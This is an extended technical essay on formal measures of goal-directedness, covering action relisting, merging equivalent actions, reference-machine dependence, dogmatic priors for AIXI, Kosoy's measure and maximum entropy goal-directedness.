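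A result in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) explains why nine x-buttons don't outweigh the rest. If a short program converts many objects into the same result, the probabilities of those objects add up to the probability of the result, up to a constant factor. The twenty-button machine has 9^10 ways to produce ten x's, but most need long programs, and together they are about as likely as the single description "ten x's". This property, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls regrouping invariance, doesn't hold when every option is given the same probability.

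The constant factor can still matter. If each translation for the twenty-button machine takes 20 bits, the margin could in principle move by 40 bits, ten times the lead "get x" originally had. The guarantee is useful only for large leads, and the program baseline tends to keep leads small. In the chess example, the goal of winning could never lead "no preference" by more than 302 bits. Hutter ignores constants of "reasonable size", and gives a length of 100 as an example, or perhaps even 2^30, but a shift of 2^30 bits, about a billion, could reverse almost any lead.

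Translations are long when the wiring has no pattern. If someone connects a thousand buttons to the three outcomes at random, the connections take about 1,585 bits to describe. Wiring that changes over time can make the translation even longer. Suppose the agent has three unmarked buttons, and a patternless schedule reshuffles which button gives which outcome before each of a thousand choices. In terms of outcomes, "x every time" may take a few dozen bits. In terms of buttons, the same behaviour takes about 1,585 bits, because each press could have been any of the three. The rarity of "get x" rises by the same amount. But if each button displays its current outcome, the translation is short, because a program can read the labels.

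The uniform baseline has the opposite weakness and gives the wrong result when some outcomes have more buttons than others. Reshuffling three buttons doesn't affect it, because each outcome still has one button and "get x" is worth 1.585 bits in either listing.

### Merging actions with the same effects

The natural remedy for duplicates is to count actions with the same effect once. On the twenty-button machine this leaves one action per outcome, and "get x" wins again. But Baram and colleagues point out that finding the duplicates requires a model that predicts what each action does and a standard for deciding whether two resulting states are the same. They partly avoid both requirements by training a program to infer, from the states before and after a step, which actions might have caused it. In a world without chance, two actions have the same effect if either could explain the same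 step.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) measured how common duplicate actions are in eight simple video games with fifteen actions each. Keshari copied 400 positions from each game, tried every action from each one, let four more steps pass without input, and compared the screen, the rewards and whether the game had ended. The fifteen actions had only four distinct effects in one game and eleven in another. In the game with four, three of the fifteen buttons move the player left, so choosing a button at random moves the player left one time in five, while choosing an effect at random does so one time in four. Over a hundred steps, "always go left" is therefore 32 bits rarer when buttons are chosen at random than when effects are.

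The results also depend on whether we merge actions separately in each position or merge only those that have the same effect in every position tested. For example, walking left has the same effect as standing still when there is a wall immediately to the left, but not elsewhere. In the game CoinRun, the entropy of a trained program's choices was 2.26 nats before merging, 1.52 after merging only actions that matched in every position tested, and 0.93 after merging separately in each position.

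Keshari points out that a five-step test can miss later effects. In StarPilot, the average score of trained programs fell from 17.9 to 14.7 when they picked the most probable group of actions and then the best action within it. With only six runs, this could be chance, but Keshari suspects that some merged actions differ in positions that random play had not reached. Skilled agents spend much of their time in such positions, and their goals are the ones we most want to identify.

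Exact duplicates are the easy case. Two routes may differ by a metre, or two buttons may deliver slightly different amounts of x. Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *No Prior Mask*, merge two actions if the distributions of the states they lead to are within a chosen divergence ε of each other, and prove a limit on how much value a policy can lose as a result. The limit is

γ·r·√(2ε) / (1 − γ)²,

where r is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor, by which each later step counts for less. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy can earn at most about 100 in total. To guarantee a loss of less than 1, ε must be below about five billionths, so the guarantee covers only actions that are almost identical. Even a tiny loss can change p, because a policy that tied with the observed agent may drop just below it.

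A threshold can still allow more than one grouping. Suppose a dial has positions 1 to 5, and we merge positions that differ by at most 1. We could form the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, or {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. If an agent wants a high setting and picks 4, the first grouping gives p = 2/3 (if 4 represents its group) and the second gives p = 1/3, a difference of one bit per choice.

Bobu and colleagues reduce the weight of each route according to how many similar routes there are, which avoids dividing routes into sharp groups. Suppose there is one route on the left and three on the right, all equally good. If the three are identical, each counts as a third of a route, and the model predicts "left" half the time. If they are half as similar to one another as identical routes, the prediction is 40 per cent, and if they are completely different it is 25 per cent. But someone has to choose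 the features used to measure similarity, and a width that sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Bobu and colleagues compute the width from a sample of routes, and acknowledge that the choice of sample can change the inference considerably.

We can merge options that are equivalent under every candidate goal, since the differences between them can't affect the result. This fails if we group the options separately for each goal. The two groups would then be x and everything else for "get x", and z and everything else for "avoid z". With both groups equally likely, each goal would score 10 bits for ten successes, and "avoid z" would win by 7 to 1 only because it is shorter.

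### Counting outcomes instead of actions

Yudkowsky's original measure ranked outcomes and needed no list of actions. On the twenty-button machine, it counts x, y and z once each, and "get x" scores highest by 4 bits. However, it also gives the agent credit for things that would have happened anyway. If all twenty buttons delivered x, every policy would get ten x's and "get x" should score −9, but counting outcomes would still give it 6.8.

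We also have to decide how to list outcomes. If x is an apple and z is a pear, a greengrocer may recognise nine kinds of apple and ten kinds of pear, and with one kind of y the scores are the same as with twenty buttons. Hutter gives a similar example about ravens. If we consider every proportion equally likely, we expect half of ravens to be black when we record them as black or not black, but a third when we record them as black, white or coloured.

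We could also count totals instead of sequences. Ten choices can produce 66 different totals of x, y and z, of which one is all x's and eleven contain no z. If all the totals are equally likely, "get x" scores −3.0 and "avoid z" scores −0.4. So "avoid z" wins even with one button per outcome, because counting totals ignores the order in which the outcomes arrived.

### Fixing a base measure

Mohammadpour and colleagues correct for the number of actions by dividing the weight of the entropy bonus by the logarithm of that number. In their example with n ways onward, the direct route then has a probability of 1/3 whatever n is. A similar correction to the goal score doesn't stop the highest-scoring goal from changing. When each choice's rarity is divided by the logarithm of the number of buttons, "get x" scores 1.0 and "avoid z" 0.7 on the three-button machine, but −6.3 and −0.7 on the twenty-button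 machine. The correction adjusts the total amount of randomness but not the uneven split of buttons, with nine for x and one for y.

Another approach is to list only the actions that should count. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) computes a language model's entropy bonus over a smaller set of tokens that varies with the input, and finds that this reduces the bias. A shorter list used for ascribing goals can't be based on the agent's own habits, because an agent that always takes x would have only x on its list. Every policy would then match every goal, and p would always be 1.

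Relisting the actions doesn't change the result if we first fix the probability of each outcome and then divide it equally among the buttons that produce that outcome. If x, y and z each get 1/3, each of the nine x-buttons gets 1/27 and each of the ten z-buttons gets 1/30. "Get x" then scores 6.8 and "avoid z" scores 2.8, however many buttons we add. For a dial, we can make the distribution uniform over speed and convert it when we want to work with energy, so the probability of a speed of at least 0.9 stays at 0.1.

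But we still have to choose the probabilities, as in Bertrand's paradox, where "a random chord of a circle" has several reasonable meanings. If we gave x, y and z probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5, relisting the buttons would still not change the result, but the ascribed goal would always be "avoid z".

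## The reference machine behind the description lengths

Even after someone has fixed the list of actions and the probability of each outcome, the goal score still depends on the reference machine, or programming language, which can affect it in three ways:

- It sets K(U), the length of each candidate goal.
- If the baseline draws random programs, it sets how often each policy comes up.
- If the environment prior is a Solomonoff prior, it sets how probable each world is.

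The goal lengths, the baseline and the environment prior need not use the same reference machine. Changing the machine for the goal lengths or the baseline can shift a margin by only a limited amount, but there is no such limit for the environment prior.

### The invariance theorem

Let M and N be two universal machines. On M, we can write an interpreter for N, a program that reads any N-program and does what N would do with it. If the interpreter has a bits, putting it in front of an N-program gives an M-program that is a bits longer. So for every object x,

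K_M(x) ≤ K_N(x) + a.

An interpreter of b bits in the other direction gives K_N(x) ≤ K_M(x) + b. This is the invariance theorem, and Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* proves it in essentially this way. The lengths a and b depend on the two machines but not on x.

Switching from M to N therefore shortens a goal's description by at most a bits or lengthens it by at most b bits. The margin contains the difference K(U2) − K(U1), so it changes by at most a + b.

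The same reasoning covers the program baseline. Every N-program for a policy has a counterpart on M that is a bits longer and comes up 2^a times less often. A set of policies is therefore at most 2^a times less likely on M than on N, and at most 2^b times less likely on N than on M. (Discarding failed programs rescales all the probabilities on a machine by the same factor, which cancels when we compare two goals.) So log2(p2/p1) also moves by at most a + b. If we change the machine for both the goal lengths and the baseline, and keep the environment prior fixed,

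|new margin − old margin| ≤ 2(a + b).

### How long an interpreter is

John Tromp's binary lambda calculus is a very compact language in which 00 begins a function, 01 applies a function to an argument, and n ones followed by a zero refer to the variable of the nth enclosing function. A program that copies its input takes 4 bits, and one that lists the prime numbers takes 167. An interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits, according to IOCCC's *2012/tromp* (2012), the page for Tromp's entry in a contest for obscure C programs.

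If two equally compact languages could interpret each other in 232 bits, the limit on the shift would be 464 bits for the goal lengths alone and 928 bits for the goal lengths and the baseline together. Other pairs need longer interpreters. Tromp's interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character commands, takes 893 bits and covers only one of the two directions.

These figures are far larger than the margins in the earlier examples, so the invariance theorem does not guarantee those rankings. "Get x" led "avoid z" by 4 bits on the three-button machine, and the goal of winning at chess could lead "no preference" by at most 302 bits under the program baseline.

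The interpreter's length is a worst case, because we can often rewrite a short program directly in the other language. Copying the input takes six Brainfuck characters, including the end marker that Tromp's interpreter expects. At 3 bits each, they take 18 bits, only 14 more than the same program in binary lambda calculus. But a shift of 14 bits would still reverse most of the rankings in the corridor.

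Watching the agent for longer can help if the baseline is uniform, because rarity then doesn't depend on the machine, and leads can grow with every choice while the limit stays at a + b. But the goal that gains the lead is often the copying goal. Under the program baseline, watching for longer doesn't help, because the chess lead can't reach the 464 bits that the guarantee requires.

### Machines built to favour one goal

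No upper limit on a + b covers all pairs of machines. Müller's example starts with an ordinary machine M and a string of a million random bits, which almost certainly has no short program on M. We then define a machine N that prints this string if its program begins with 0. If the program begins with 1, N passes the rest of it to M. N is universal because it can run everything that M can, with one extra bit. But the string's description length is about a million bits on M and one bit on N.

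We can replace the string with any goal. For the forty-step agent whose eight left moves have no pattern, the copying goal took 31.2 bits and scored 8.8 under the uniform baseline, just ahead of "go right" with 8.4. On a machine with a one-bit code for the copying goal, that goal scores 39. "Go right" takes one bit more than before and scores 7.4, so the copying goal's lead grows from 0.4 bits to 31.6.

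The program baseline limits this trick if other programs can reuse the machine's short code for the goal. A short goal should then have a short brute-force optimizer, which limits the goal's rarity. In the chess example, the goal took 2,000 bits and the brute-force player 2,300, so the highest possible score was 300. If a machine has a one-bit code that prints the goal but can't appear inside another program, the brute-force player still has to spell out the rules of chess and takes 2,301 bits, so the highest possible score rises to 2,300. If the language instead offers the goal as a library function that any program can call for 10 bits, the brute-force player takes 310 bits and the highest possible score stays at 300.

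The limit on the copying goal has the same weakness. It relied on c, the number of bits of extra instructions needed to turn the goal into a policy, being small. On a machine with an isolated one-bit code for the copying goal, c is about the length of the whole policy. Universality doesn't guarantee that one program can use another with only a few extra bits, although ordinary programming languages allow it.

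Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, a critical survey of the theory, points out that the effect of changing machines depends on whether the machines or the string are fixed first. For any two fixed machines, the difference in description length per symbol goes to zero as the strings get longer. But if the string is fixed first, the choice of machines can make the difference any size. People who ascribe goals are usually in this second situation, because they have a short list of fairly simple goals before they choose a machine.

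### When the machine supplies the beliefs

Changing the machine behind the environment prior also changes each world's probability by a bounded factor. But which policies match depends on expected values, which depend on these probabilities, so a small change in the probabilities can have an unbounded effect on p.

Suppose the walker turned right at all ten forks and wants money. In one possible world each right turn earns a coin, and in another each left turn does. If the prior gives these worlds probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, right turns are the worse choice, so every policy does at least as well as the walker's and p is 1. If the program for the first world is one bit shorter on another machine, that world's odds double from 2:3 to 4:3. Right turns become the better choice, and p falls to 1/1024 under the fair-coin baseline. Over a thousand forks, the same one-bit change would add 1,000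 bits of rarity.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly such changes can affect the ideal agent AIXI. Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The construction has three steps:

1. Take the ordinary Solomonoff mixture of worlds, with rewards between 0 and 1.
2. Define a new world that behaves exactly like this mixture while the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
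3. Build a prior that gives the new world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that acting leads to hell. Even if acting would bring the maximum reward in every ordinary world, its expected value is only about 0.0099. So doing nothing is the best choice as long as its expected value is above 0.01. Experience doesn't weaken the belief, because the new world and the ordinary mixture give the same observations to an agent that does nothing. The agent could learn more only by taking an action it expects to be disastrous.

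This prior is still a Solomonoff prior for some universal machine, and that machine need not be far from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine requires an interpreter of log2(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The interpreter for running the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary one is at most as long as a self-interpreter plus the lengths of the policy and of ε, and a constant. "Do nothing" is a very short policy, so in a compact language this total may be only a few hundred bits, and two reasonable languages can easily differ by that much.

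### The Legg–Hutter intelligence measure

The same construction undermines a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy π as its average reward across computable worlds, weighted by a Solomonoff prior:

Υ(π) = the sum over worlds ν of w(ν)·V(π, ν),

where w(ν) is the world's prior weight and V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π in that world, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure.

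Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score if it uses a suitable dogmatic prior instead. We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose a measure gives weight 1 − ε to a world where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. Every computable policy, including "do nothing", also comes within ε of the highest score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the machine.

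Their "indifference prior" removes all differences between policies for an agent that lives for m steps. The machine first reads m random bits, which determine whether it swaps the agent's action for the opposite one at each step. The actions that reach the world are therefore random, whatever the agent does. Every policy then does equally well on any goal that concerns only what the agent observes, so p is 1 and the shortest such goal scores highest. When m is large, this machine is further from an ordinary one than the dogmatic machine is, because running ordinary programs on it takes m extra bits. Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

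A dogmatic prior can also make opposite goals equally good explanations of the same behaviour. Suppose a walker turns right eight times and left twice, collecting a red coin for each right turn and a blue coin for each left turn. The goals "most red coins" and "most blue coins" each take 6 bits to describe. With ordinary beliefs and a fair-coin baseline, they score −1.8 and −6.0. Suppose instead that the prior is 99 per cent certain that any departure from this exact walk would leave the walker with no coins. Any other walk then has an expected value of at most 0.1 coins of either colour, while the actual walk yields eight red and two blue. No other walk does as well on either goal, so both goals score 4.

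Watching this walker for longer wouldn't tell us which prior to use, since both priors agree about the path it took. The tail probability depends on untried policies, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but not necessarily the value of policies it never tries.

### Charging for the agent's beliefs

Kosoy pointed out this weakness of the Legg–Hutter measure in 2020 and claimed that goal-directed intelligence, as defined in that year's proposal, differs between reference machines only by a constant. Kosoy's 2023 measure g achieves this by counting the description length of the machine that supplies the agent's beliefs as well as that of its goal. It defines all description lengths relative to a fixed reference machine.

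We may therefore explain an agent's behaviour by dogmatic beliefs, but the length of their description counts against the explanation. If the agent follows a patternless policy of a million bits, a machine that is dogmatic about this policy also takes about a million bits to describe. The shortest matching policy is no longer than the observed one, so the dogmatic explanation scores roughly zero. Changing the reference machine now affects only description lengths. If the interpreters between the two machines take a and b bits, g changes by at most a + b.

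When both the goal and the beliefs have to be inferred, however, a change in one can offset a change in the other. A reward of 2 with probability 0.75 adds as much to an expected value as a reward of 3 with probability 0.5. Kosoy suggests that we should expect to recover only the product of the probabilities and the utilities.

The simpler measure g0 avoids this ambiguity by fixing the environment prior in advance:

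g0(π₀) = the maximum over U of [ the smallest K(π′) − K(U) ],

where π′ ranges over the policies that match for U under the fixed prior. Kosoy notes that g0 is approximately invariant if we keep this prior and change only the machine that measures K. If we change the machine behind the prior as well, the guarantee is lost.

A stable g0 doesn't guarantee a stable goal. A rock does nothing, which takes only a few bits to describe, so its g0 is at most a few bits plus a constant. Many goals come about equally close to that maximum, and their order could easily change in another language. Kosoy doesn't expect a rock to have a well-defined goal, but does expect the ascribed goal to be fairly stable for agents with a very high g0.

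Suppose an agent's best goal scores 10,000 bits and a + b is 464. On the new machine this goal still scores at least 9,536, and no other goal rises by more than 464. Any goal that scored below 9,072 therefore can't become the best goal, which rules out "no preference" and the copying goal. But several goals may have scored above 9,072, and we can't tell from a high g0 whether they differ in any way that matters.

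### The conjecture that goals are unique

For ideal agents, Kosoy conjectured that two goals with the same AIXI policy must be locally equivalent. This means that every infinite history has a neighbourhood, made up of histories that share a long enough beginning with it, in which one goal equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The number and the constant may differ between neighbourhoods. Kosoy didn't expect the goals to match everywhere, because a few small changes in reward may leave the best policy unchanged.

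The conjecture is false as stated because one can change a goal's values after an action that the agent never takes. Letting goals depend only on observations might repair it, but another commenter argued that this version fails too, using two goals that both reward an unbroken run of one observation from the start. We can illustrate this with values of 1 − 2^(−n) and 1 − 3^(−n) for a run of length n. Both approach 1 as the run gets longer, but at different rates, so no single multiplier and constant can turn one into the other for all long runs.

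To make the same policy best for both goals, the commenter built a machine whose prior gives a probability of 3/4 to a simple world, where the first action always produces the rewarded observation and the second always produces a different one. After any number of steps taking the first action, continuing gains at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375 of the value still available under the first goal, while switching gains at most 0.25. Under the second goal, continuing gains at least 0.5. So "always take the first action" is best for both goals at every step.

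This policy is short and computable, so its g0 is finite. The conjecture might still hold if we also required g0 to be infinite. The commenter suspected that the problem would remain, but found it hard to construct an example with an uncomputable policy.

We could also compare the goals only on histories that the agent's policy can produce. That would deal with actions the agent never takes, but it would make the result less useful for Kosoy's main purpose, an AI that infers a person's goals and pursues them better than the person can. Such an AI would reach situations that the person's policy never leads to, and it would need to know how well they satisfy the person's goals.

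### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to remove the dependence on the machine altogether, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. The rigged machine with the million random bits can simulate the ordinary one using a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate the rigged one.

To turn this into a probability for each machine, Müller defined a random walk. It starts with a universal machine, which receives one random bit. The bit may change how the machine treats all later input, so the result is in effect a different machine. That machine receives another random bit, and so on, excluding any bit that would lead to a machine that isn't universal. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, natural machines should come up often and rigged ones rarely. We could then average over all machines, weighted by these frequencies.

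Müller proved that the walk has no such stable frequencies. The proof uses a machine that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block consists only of zeros, the machine turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it becomes a slightly different machine and moves on to the next block. The chance of turning into an ordinary universal machine is 1/2 at the first block and halves with each block after that. With a probability of about 0.29, this never happens, and the walk passes through new machines forever.

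Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies. One example is a set in which every machine resets to the same reference machine whenever a certain string of bits appears. But Müller also proved that none of these sets is uniquely natural. We can relabel the outputs of all the machines in any such set by a computable one-to-one rule. The relabelled set also has stable frequencies, but it assigns each string's old probability to a different string.

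Müller illustrates this with a box of gas. One physicist might record the particles' positions before their velocities, and another might do the reverse. The same state then corresponds to two strings, which may have different description lengths. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity and fail, though he does not prove this for other methods.

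Goals also have to be written as strings. A computable relabelling could swap the string for "go right" with the string for a goal of copying a patternless list of turns, and both labellings would be equally valid mathematically. Most people would reject the swapped labelling because they regard "right" as a basic term and a particular list of forty turns as a compound one. This reason to prefer some machines comes from our concepts, not from the theory of computation.

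Leike and Hutter discuss another suggestion, which is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from a reference machine. They point out that this moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. It also may not exclude the worst cases, because a machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing can have fairly short interpreters in both directions.

### Whether simplicity is the right thing to favour

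Kosoy and Appel recommended simplicity priors for both the baseline and the environment without deriving them. The usual defence of such priors is that they lead to good predictions. A Solomonoff predictor averages the forecasts of a class of hypotheses that includes every computable one, and it eventually predicts well if a computable process generates the data.

Sterkenburg argues that simplicity contributes little to this success. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, the average assigns any data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. With the logarithmic measure of error, the predictor's total error therefore exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most log2(1/w) bits, however long the data. For a starting weight of 1/1000, the excess is at most about 10 bits. The bound holds for any positive weights, including ones that favour complicated hypotheses.

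Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that the same class of priors can arise in several ways. We can feed universal machines fair coin tosses, or bits from many other computable random sources, for which shorter programs are not systematically more likely. We can also average over the hypotheses directly with any computable set of positive weights. All these priors predict well because each gives every hypothesis in the class some weight. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) summarizes an earlier version of Sterkenburg's critique, in which the argument for simplicity reduces to an assumption that the world is computable.

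This defence is even weaker for the goal score. A predictor's hypotheses gain or lose weight as data arrive, so a poor choice of starting weights does limited harm. But the baseline ξ is a distribution over policies that the agent might have followed, and we don't update it however much of the agent's behaviour we see.

Even in prediction, more data doesn't always remove the effect of the choice of machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) grants that Solomonoff priors from different machines converge as data accumulate, but notes that computable approximations to them don't always converge. A defender therefore can't use convergence to answer the objection that predictions depend on the machine and also use approximations to answer the objection that the exact priors can't be computed. Sterkenburg adds that, for any two Solomonoff predictors, their predictions never converge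 on some sequences.

No computable approximation can keep the original guarantee either. For any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Sterkenburg also shows that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's on some machine, so the advice to approximate the ideal doesn't rule out any computable predictor.

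A practical version of the goal score would have to replace K with something computable, such as the length of a compressed file. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* offers a possible candidate. It reports that when a network's weights were drawn at random, the probability of each resulting function roughly followed 2 to the power of minus its complexity, as estimated by a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting, but objects to treating one compression algorithm as a stand-in for universal simplicity. The algorithm favours particular kinds of pattern, and we need to ask where those patterns are common. The same question applies to a language for describing goals. If "go right" is short in that language and "go right except on every fifth step" is long, whoever chose the language has already assumed something about what agents are likely to want.

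## Proposals for a baseline that is not arbitrary

A preference for short programs narrows the choice of baseline to one family, but the baseline still depends on the programming language, and Müller's result suggests that mathematics alone is unlikely to determine which language to use. Other arguments for a particular baseline are based on symmetry or on what would have happened without the agent. Some proposals don't use random policies at all.

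### Indifference and symmetry

The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to possibilities that we have no reason to tell apart. The principle of maximum entropy extends it to cases where we know something, by choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. If we know only the list of options, it gives the uniform distribution over that list, so we can apply either principle only after choosing the list.

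In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended the answer 1/2 in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). Bertrand's question doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer can't depend on them. If someone throws long straws onto a floor and two observers draw circles of different sizes in different places, both should expect the same distribution of chords relative to their own circle. In the only distribution that meets this requirement, a chord is equally likely to lie at any distance from the centre.

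Nicholas Shackel objected in 2007 that Jaynes had answered a narrower question than Bertrand's, which was about chords in general and not about thrown straws. Alon Drory argued in 2015 that the same symmetries, applied to different ways of selecting a chord, yield each of Bertrand's three answers. Symmetry gives a unique answer only after someone has described the selection procedure.

The corridor with ten forks has the same difficulty. If we require that swapping the labels "left" and "right" at any single fork makes no difference, every sequence of turns must have the same probability, and ten right turns have a rarity of 10 bits. We could instead require only that swapping the labels at all the forks together makes no difference. A random bias drawn once for the whole walk also meets this weaker requirement, and it gives ten right turns a rarity of 3.5 bits. A random memoryless rule meets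 it too, and gives them a rarity of 1 bit. The weaker requirement is reasonable if the forks look alike, because "right" then means the same thing at each one.

We could require the baseline to stay the same under any relabelling of actions that leaves every consequence unchanged. On the machine with nine buttons for x, one for y and ten for z, swapping two x-buttons changes no consequence, so the nine must be equally likely. Swapping an x-button with the y-button does change the consequences, so the requirement doesn't fix the total probability of x compared with y or z. Whether we ascribe "get x" or "avoid z" to the agent depends on those relative probabilities.

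### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues instead apply maximum entropy to agents that pursue a goal, and measure how much better these agents predict the observed behaviour than uniformly random choice does. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To compute it, take a goal U and a level of success that some policy can reach. Among all the policies with that expected utility, find the one whose actions are the least predictable. Repeating this for every level gives a family of imperfect agents, from hopeless to perfect, that assume nothing about the agent except how well it does. If the agent always sees the current state of its world, the family has a simple form. Each member π_β chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value allows for equally imperfect choices later on. With β = 0 the choice is uniform,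 and as β grows the policy approaches a perfect one. Then

MEG = the maximum over β of E[ the sum over decisions of ( log π_β(action taken) − log(1/N) ) ],

where N is the number of actions available at that decision and E is an average over what the observed policy does.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a mouse that can smell whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best predictor in the family also assigns that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for a fair coin, so MEG is 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, or one bit.

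MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling a utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG, that uniformly random behaviour gets zero, and that no system is goal-directed towards something it can't affect. MEG also avoids two problems of the tail probability. The random lamps raised the rarity of "always right" to 2,046 bits, but MEG stays at 10 bits because it counts only the ten decisions the walker makes. We also don't have to decide what a random walker would have done if the lamps had shown other colours. MEG compares predictions instead of expected values, so a coin-tosser can be a single policy.

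In a world without chance, we can compare MEG directly with the rarity, log2(1/p), under the fair coin. The two are equal for an agent that serves its goal perfectly. For an agent that makes nine right turns out of ten, MEG is 5.3 bits and the rarity is 6.5 bits. For eight right turns, they are 2.8 and 4.2 bits. If an agent does better than chance, its MEG can't exceed its rarity. This follows from the Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on tail probabilities.

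This close relationship means that MEG also depends on how someone lists the actions. On the twenty-button machine, an agent that gets x ten times has a MEG of 11.5 bits for "get x" and 10 bits for "avoid z", the same as the rarities under the uniform baseline. With one button per outcome, the figures are 15.8 and 5.8 bits. MEG subtracts the prediction of a uniform choice so that zero means "no better than chance", but chance itself depends on how the buttons are listed.

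### From measuring goals to choosing between them

MEG measures how strongly behaviour points to a given goal, but it needs additions before it can be used to choose between goals. An agent that does as badly as possible at a goal gets the same MEG as one that does as well as possible. If an agent turns right ten times, the goals "most right turns" and "fewest right turns" therefore both get 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the measure negative whenever the agent does worse than random, which would distinguish the two goals.

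MEG also does not penalize complicated goals. If the class of goals is broad enough to include copying a policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for that goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by restricting what goals may be about, for example by allowing goals about the mouse's position but not its movements. They mention a penalty for complexity as an alternative. If each goal's description length is subtracted from its score, the forty-step agent that goes left on every fifth step scores 6.1 for "go right" and 30 for copying, so copying still scores much higher.

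Without this penalty, the apparent goal changed in an experiment with CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while wind pushes it upwards with probability 0.3. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and measured the best policy for each target. MEG for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more policies did well. But MEG stayed high when a neural network searched for the goal that maximised it. The best policy heads for the nearest target squares, so it looks strongly directed at those squares alone. A length penalty could restore the wider goal if that goal's description were short enough.

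MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects the outcome only through some intermediate variable, MEG for goals about that variable is at least as high as MEG for goals about the outcome. For example, if the walker can be paid only by leaving through the exit, MEG is at least as high for goals about leaving as for goals about money. This helps us detect that a system has *some* goal, since we needn't look far into the future, but it doesn't show which goal is final.

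Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other. They accept that MEG is zero here, but object that zero is also the highest possible value in this grid, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. If MEG measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, zero is the right answer, because the mouse's behaviour in this grid can't show whether it wants cheese, though its behaviour in a grid with cheese could.

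Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. Each added condition gives a slightly different goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which one the player has. Under the goal score, an added condition is justified only if it adds more bits of rarity than it adds to the length of the goal's description. But the rarity depends on the baseline and the length depends on the language, so this rule doesn't refute their conclusion that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

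They also object to models with one agent in a world that doesn't respond to it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, including whether a move away from the cheese is a bluff. The goal score accounts for all of this only through the environment prior ζ. Two observers who agree on the baseline may still disagree about whether a mouse played well if they expect different moves from its rival.

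### What would have happened otherwise

A baseline might also describe what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which represents our beliefs about the world if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. It then applies Yudkowsky's measure with these probabilities instead of counting every outcome once.

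If the baseline is what happens when the agent does nothing, the agent gets no credit for things that would have happened anyway. This baseline is also less arbitrary when there is a natural way of doing nothing. For example, someone can leave a thermostat switched off for a week and record the temperatures.

Often there is no way to set a baseline without making an arbitrary choice. A walker who does nothing never reaches the second fork, so any goal that requires passing a fork has a default probability of zero and an infinite score. If we let the walker drift down the corridor instead, we have to choose the probability of each turn, which is again arbitrary. One commenter on the post illustrated the general problem by noting that tacos are easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. A good default distribution should reflect that difference, but to build one we would already need to know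 what makes some tasks harder than others. The commenter considered finding this distribution to be the entire problem.

Another commenter objected that the figure depends on what the observer knows. Someone who understands the agent completely will never be surprised by what it achieves, so nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply was that the measure is how surprising the outcome would be if no optimizer were present, whatever the observer believes. This answers the objection as it applies to knowledge of the agent, but observers with different knowledge of the surroundings will still disagree about what would happen by default.

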